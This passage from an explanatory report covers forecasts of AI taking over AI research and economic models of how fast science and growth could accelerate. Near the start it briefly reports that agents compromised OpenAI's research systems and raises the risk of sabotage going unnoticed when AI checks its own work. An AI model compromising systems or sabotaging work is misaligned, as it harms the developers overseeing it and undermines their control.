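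Anthropic also tested judgement more directly, by taking 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course and asking its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' decisions. It preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model from April 2026 64% of the time. The models are improving, but Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so the test can't show that the models have better judgement than researchers.

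At OpenAI, high-level planning still makes up very little of what agents produce. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of AI-written code is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. Letting AI approve its own work would remove this bottleneck but make mistakes and sabotage harder to catch. Such problems have already delayed work at OpenAI, which discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research systems and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks.

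### When might AI take over AI research?

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

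The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group said its forecasts had become only slightly earlier. They changed much more in November, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, including the guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Until then, even the member with the earliest forecast for the superhuman researcher had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

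The earlier AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, at least in its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is useful evidence about AI's reasoning, but AI researchers, unlike mathematicians, often need a large computer to test each idea.

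Ege Erdil, who has also estimated how strongly software responds to research, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. But he still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The predictions also refer to different events, since AI could take over AI research well before it can do every other job.

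### Would other sciences speed up too?

Other sciences would benefit first through cheaper and more capable AI. Suppose the software loop cut the cost of AI research labour to a hundredth of the level Anthropic assumes in its estimates for different fields. In a field where only 4% of the work is physical, AI that could do all the non-physical work would let a fixed budget produce about 240 times as much research as without AI, up from 13 times before the price cut, according to the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5. In a laboratory field where 40% of the work is physical, the gain would rise only from 3.3 to 5.8 times.

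Improvements in AI may not carry over evenly to other fields either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI system might become very good at speeding up the code used to train AI without learning much about how cells respond to a drug. They expect the first big gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry. In biology, checking a model's answer may still require new experiments.

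Some discoveries in AI research could help with that too. The most valuable might be a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples. Biologists often have only a few dozen measurements to work with, so this would help them more than another model trained on millions of programs. Cunningham and colleagues think that even an AI system built to do well on narrow tests might find such a method, but nobody yet knows how likely that is.

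## How fast could science go over the coming decades?

Better AI would speed up research in fields well beyond AI, and several researchers have modelled the possible effects on technology and incomes. Their results vary widely. One model produces a century of progress within ten years, another puts average income in 2060 only 13% above its present trend, and in a third, growth heads towards infinity within six years. All three assume that ideas get harder to find. They differ mainly in how quickly machines take over the work that people still do.

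The first model in the table comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The "weak links" model is by Jones and Tonetti, who run it once assuming automation continues at its past pace and once assuming all machines improve as fast as computers have. The "linked sectors" model is by Davidson and colleagues.

| Model | What AI and other machines take over | How fast | How easily tasks substitute | Result |
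|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century in a decade | All the thinking in research | AI research effort grows at least fivefold a year | Easily (σ = 1 when physical work is included) | Over 300 years of progress in ten |
| Weak links, past pace | More and more tasks across the economy, including research | 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year at first | With difficulty (σ = 0.3) | Income 13% above trend in 2060 |
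| Weak links, computer pace | The same | 4% a year at first | With difficulty (σ = 0.3) | Growth of nearly 10% in 2040, explosive before 2060 |
| Linked sectors | All software research, and 5% of tasks in other sectors | Full automation of software research is the starting point | Matters little if automation spreads fast enough | Explosive growth within six years |

### A century of progress in ten years

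MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort (S) it would take to make technology improve ten times as fast as usual for ten years. Their decade starts when AI can do almost all the thinking human researchers do. In 2025 they thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it within a few years.

At the usual exponents, raising technology growth tenfold, from 1.25% to 12.5% a year, requires an immediate jump in research effort of 10^(1/0.75) = 21.5 times. Effort must then grow 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find ten times as fast. Over a decade, that growth multiplies effort by another 1.4^10 = 29 times, bringing it to 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times its original level.

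That figure is slightly low. A century's worth of progress makes ideas as hard to find as they would be after a normal century, and over a normal century, effort growing 4% a year rises 50-fold. Using 50 instead of 29 gives a total of about 1,100. The gap comes from compounding the 40% only once a year. It makes little difference to the argument because the expected supply of AI research is so much larger.

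MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year. Their cautious case assumes that training runs stop growing, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and computing power only doubles. AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or nearly 10 million-fold over the decade.

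They calculate that technology would end up about 50 times as advanced, equal to more than 300 years of normal progress. Solving the equation exactly, for effort that grows continuously, gives

A^2.4 = 1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × (5^7.5 − 1)/(0.75 × ln 5) ≈ 4,343

so A is about 33, equal to 280 years of progress. Calculating in yearly steps would explain their higher figure. Either way, the cautious case produces far more than a century of progress, as long as thinking is all that research needs.

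### What physical limits do to the calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse account for research's need for equipment and experiments by replacing S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of US research spending. Thinking then has to rise a further 3.7-fold to produce the initial jump, and grow 43% faster afterwards. Their cautious case still gives about 170 years of progress.

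But this formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1, so that enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of experiments. The table shows the effect of lower values, including the 0.5 suggested by the study of research teams. The rows with σ below 1 assume that thinking is unlimited and free from the first day, and that physical inputs start at 30% of costs and, except in the last row, grow 4% a year.

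| Assumption about physical work | Normal years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| None needed | 280 |
| σ = 1 | 170 |
| σ = 0.7 | 45 |
| σ = 0.5 | 21 |
| σ = 0.3 | 14 |
| σ = 0.5, and physical inputs double every 2.5 years | 42 |

At σ = 0.5, even infinite intelligence would only about double the decade's progress. Achieving a century of progress in that decade would also take nearly 200 times as much physical research capacity. The case for a century of progress in a decade therefore depends much more on robots and factories than the original calculation suggests.

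MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical capacity to grow quickly too. In one of their examples, automated factories build more factories and double in number about every 2.5 years, the rate in the last row of the table. In another, a $100,000 robot works around the clock and replaces $250,000 of human labour a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it pays for itself within six months. A stock of robots that doubled every six months would easily provide the physical capacity needed, but this assumes that a robot can do whatever a technician does.

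They also argue that AI would let scientists learn far more from each experiment, which is plausible and would amount to a higher σ. Their other main argument is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could produce a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. This works if progress means a list of discoveries, but less well if it means productivity or income, because a fast-improving sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its products get cheap. They acknowledge that problem in a footnote.

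### Can ten million times as many researchers work at once?

There may also be a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. The idea production function has no such limit, since doubling research effort, S, always speeds up progress by the same proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress depends on the logarithm of S. Ten million times as much effort then raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, thirteen times the old rate, but only by the end of the decade. Growth averages about 10.5% over the ten years, which adds up to 70 years of normal progress. This version leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

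Trammell (2026) has since developed the objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Even if a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, its productivity wouldn't double in ten minutes, because engineers have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the tools that let people and AI systems divide up the work and combine the results. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one such tool.

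Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If these tools improve as quickly as research effort grows, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever. Nobody has measured which case applies. The objection also leaves out some advantages of AI researchers, who can start with everything their colleagues know and can each become smarter.

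### Why Jones and Tonetti expect a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a set of essential tasks, each done by people or machines. A firm hands a task to machines when they become cheaper than people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people do. The difference is at least 3 percentage points a year in every US sector the study examines. Machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Had automation stopped in 1950, private businesses would have missed at least 87% of the productivity growth since then.

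Machines also do some of the research. More automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines and lead to more automation. In the long run, income per person grows at roughly

0.5% + x/(1 − σ)

where 0.5% is how fast people get better at their tasks and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At the past rate of 1.7% and with σ = 0.3, this gives 2.9%. Other factors hold the model's growth down to 2% at first, and it rises to only 2.5% by 2075.

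The model can be used to estimate how much infinite intelligence would raise output. If AI did all cognitive work perfectly and for free, and that work accounts for a third of the economy, then with σ = 0.3 output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) = 1.19, or 19%. It would rise by 50% with σ = 0.5 and more than triple with σ = 0.75.

In the computer-pace version, growth is 4.2% when the simulation starts in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. The US economy has not been growing at 4% since 2020, so it's better to read this as a path of about 40 years that starts whenever machines in general begin improving like computers. In updated numbers that Jones presented in May 2026, income is 15% above trend in 2060 in the slow version, and growth is 13% in 2040 in the fast one.

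Growth eventually explodes in this model if the feedback is strong enough. Jones and Tonetti approximate its strength by dividing the result of the formula above by the economy's total growth rate of 3%, and growth explodes if the ratio is above 1. The ratio is about 2 in the fast version and just under 1 in the slow one. On this approximation, the threshold is an automation rate of 1.75% a year, almost exactly the rate they estimate for the past. Even the slow version would eventually reach growth of 19% a year, though not for centuries. The model is therefore much more informative about the next fifty years than about whether growth ever explodes.

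Its weakest input is the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in the private economy falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

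### How linked sectors could produce an explosion

Davidson and colleagues model growth with two kinds of feedback. Better technology in one sector makes research more productive in that sector and in others, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

A simplified version with only two sectors, software and everything else, shows how the condition works. Let a be the percentage by which software improves again, through its own loop, after an initial improvement of 1%. Let b be the same for the rest of the economy, and let c be the effect that travels from one sector to the other and back. Growth explodes if a or b is above 1, or if

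c > (1 − a)(1 − b)

With the usual exponents, b is about 0.47, because 1% better technology eventually raises output by 1.5%, and 1.5% more research raises technology by 0.47%. If AI does all software research and 5% of other research, a 1% improvement in software raises other technology by only 0.05 × 0.31 = 0.016%, which in turn funds a little more software research. On these numbers, growth explodes if a is above 0.96. If AI does 20% of other research, the threshold falls to 0.85.

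The links between sectors can therefore cause an explosion when the software loop is almost strong enough to cause one by itself, but 5% automation elsewhere isn't enough when the loop is weak. Fully automated software research is probably the main reason for the explosion within six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. Most central estimates of a (called r in earlier sections) are above 1, but they fall below 1 if experiments need a growing supply of chips.

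Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI automates tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two requirements for this. AI has to become cheaper to run, because otherwise the number of AI researchers stays fixed. It also has to take over the tasks that only people can do. If it does so too slowly, those tasks make up a growing share of the cost of research until the speed of research is limited by how fast people can do them.

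### Which assumption matters most?

The models are easier to compare when each is expressed as the share of remaining human work that machines take over each year. To multiply research effort by 620 with a fixed number of people, machines would have to take over all but 4% of the research tasks people do now if σ is 0.5, or all but about 1% if σ is 0.3. (This uses the bottleneck formula and assumes everyone moves to the remaining tasks.) Doing this in a decade would require machines to take over 27% to 36% of the remaining work each year, compared with starting rates of 1.7% and 4% in Jones and Tonetti.

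This difference in speed affects growth more than the difference in σ does. In the growth formula from the weak-links model, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds one percentage point to growth, but making automation ten times as fast raises growth from 2.9% to about 25%. The elasticity σ matters most if automation stops partway, for example because AI can do all desk work but robots remain clumsy.

Bayesian Investor, a blog that criticised the weak-links model in July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and other resources would then limit growth, but human labour mostly wouldn't. Jones and Tonetti give examples of jobs that people will probably do for decades, including comforting a confused patient with dementia and rewiring an old building. The blog's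 forecast for robots is bold and its evidence comes largely from progress on cognitive tasks, but it is right to focus on when robots will match people at physical work.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes more technical criticisms of the weak-links model. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies would direct research at whatever was holding them back. It has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no "digital workers" whose number can grow through investment. Its parameters come from decades in which nothing like today's AI existed. Coey admits that listing missing features is much easier than building a model that includes them. Davidson and colleagues' model includes a separate AI research sector, which is one reason its result is so different.

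The opposite criticism applies to the fast models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking will be the last weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the work, the other 1% prevents growth from becoming infinite. But this limit could still be very high. If all researchers moved to checking, the bottleneck formula allows research to rise 100-fold at σ = 0 and 10,000-fold at σ = 0.5. The difference between finite and infinite growth, which depends on full automation, may therefore matter much less in practice than in the mathematics.

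### Sceptical simulations

Almeida and colleagues concluded in January 2024 that a growth explosion was not imminent. They built three models of how AI could affect the production of ideas. In the first, AI helps researchers rule out dead ends. In the second, it forms its own research sector, and in the third, it makes earlier discoveries easier to build on. In the simulations, growth explodes only under very particular combinations of parameters, which the team considers unlikely, or for a short time while AI research overshoots its long-run pace.

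In the second model, which is the most useful for comparison, AI makes ordinary researchers more productive and ordinary technology makes AI researchers more productive. Growth explodes only if the ratio of λ to β in one sector times the same ratio in the other is above 1. With ratios of 0.31 for ordinary technology and 1.2 for AI software, the product is 0.375, so growth doesn't explode. But if the number of researchers in each sector grows 4% a year, even this sceptical model has growth in ordinary technology settling at 4.4% a year, more than three times the usual 1.25%.

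The model also leaves out the feedback loop that matters most to Davidson and colleagues, in which AI does AI research. Almeida and colleagues deliberately set aside AI that could replace human workers in general, which they said existed only in science fiction. That was defensible in 2024, but it means the paper can't be evidence against models of full automation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also make this point, and correctly note that the paper contains a calculation error. The first model's equation for a constant population swaps two terms, so the published formula has technology growing faster when ideas are harder to find. The error doesn't affect the second model.

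Some forecasts for the next decade are even lower. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Neither estimate helps much in judging what would happen if AI took over research.

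### What to watch over the next few years

National growth statistics will be slow to settle the argument. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised US data had begun to show productivity gains from AI. But an extra half a percentage point of growth would fit almost any of these models, because the slow one starts with a small acceleration and in the fast ones growth might not take off until full automation. Growth of 6% or 7% in 2030 would rule out the slow version of the weak-links model, while growth of 2% would only show that the change hadn't started by then.

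A better early sign is how quickly the human share of research shrinks. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that needed more than high-level supervision fell by a quarter between March and August 2026. At that rate it would fall by about half each year, faster than a century of progress in a decade would require. But this is one company's own measure, in a field where nearly all the work happens on computers, and AI has presumably taken over the easiest tasks first. A similar trend in chemistry or biology laboratories would be much stronger evidence for the fast models. If the human share levels off at, say, 30% to 40% because people still have to do the physical work, the weak-links model will look more plausible.

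The important test for robots is whether one machine can do many different jobs in an ordinary laboratory for less than a technician's pay. Sales of robots that repeat a single procedure would be weak evidence of this.

Research budgets could also give a clue about σ. When σ is below 1, making a task cheaper lowers its share of total spending, even though people use more of it. Jones notes that this happened with computers, which have become widespread while information technology's share of US output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since the 1980s. If AI gets much cheaper and laboratories spend a growing share of their money on experiments, bottlenecks are probably strong. The comparison should include only tasks that AI already does, because taking over new tasks raises AI's share of spending.

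The best test of the software loop would be a period when AI companies' computing power was no longer growing quickly. If progress still accelerated, AI research would have to be sustaining it.

Trammell proposes an experiment that researchers could run now. They would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. If 10,000 agents barely outperformed 1,000, the limit on parallel work would already be close. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast that limit moves. The experiment would cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI research, and it would help test an assumption behind most forecasts of an explosion.

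### When some fields race ahead

Mathematics and software would probably advance much faster than fields that depend on slow experiments, and none of the models implies that all of science would speed up together. Economic statistics could understate the change. In the weak-links model, unlimited free software would make the United States only about 1% to 2% richer, because software accounts for about 2% of the economy. Science could therefore produce a century's worth of theorems and algorithms in ten years while average incomes stayed close to their previous trend.

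Medicine would lag noticeably. If software advanced ten times as fast as usual and a new drug still took 11 years to reach patients, software would make 110 years of normal progress while that drug was being developed and approved. By then, AI might have found several better candidates that still needed trials. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that longer, healthier lives could matter more than AI's effect on economic growth. If so, some of the most valuable benefits would come from one of the slower fields.

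The harms of AI may come sooner than its benefits. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits, because most of them have to improve before the economy does, but someone who wants to cause damage only has to break one. An AI system that is superhuman at programming might add little to total output but still help a criminal attack the financial system. If AI made it easier to design a virus, slow progress in medicine would add to the danger, since a vaccine would still need testing and manufacturing.

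Public institutions would also have less time to react. A law that takes five years to pass would arrive after 50 years' worth of change in the fastest fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

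AI advisers could help officials understand new developments faster, but some delays come from fixed procedures. In 2020, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have added to the delay. Governments can shorten waits like this before AI speeds up the science, and doing so is much easier than shortening the trials.
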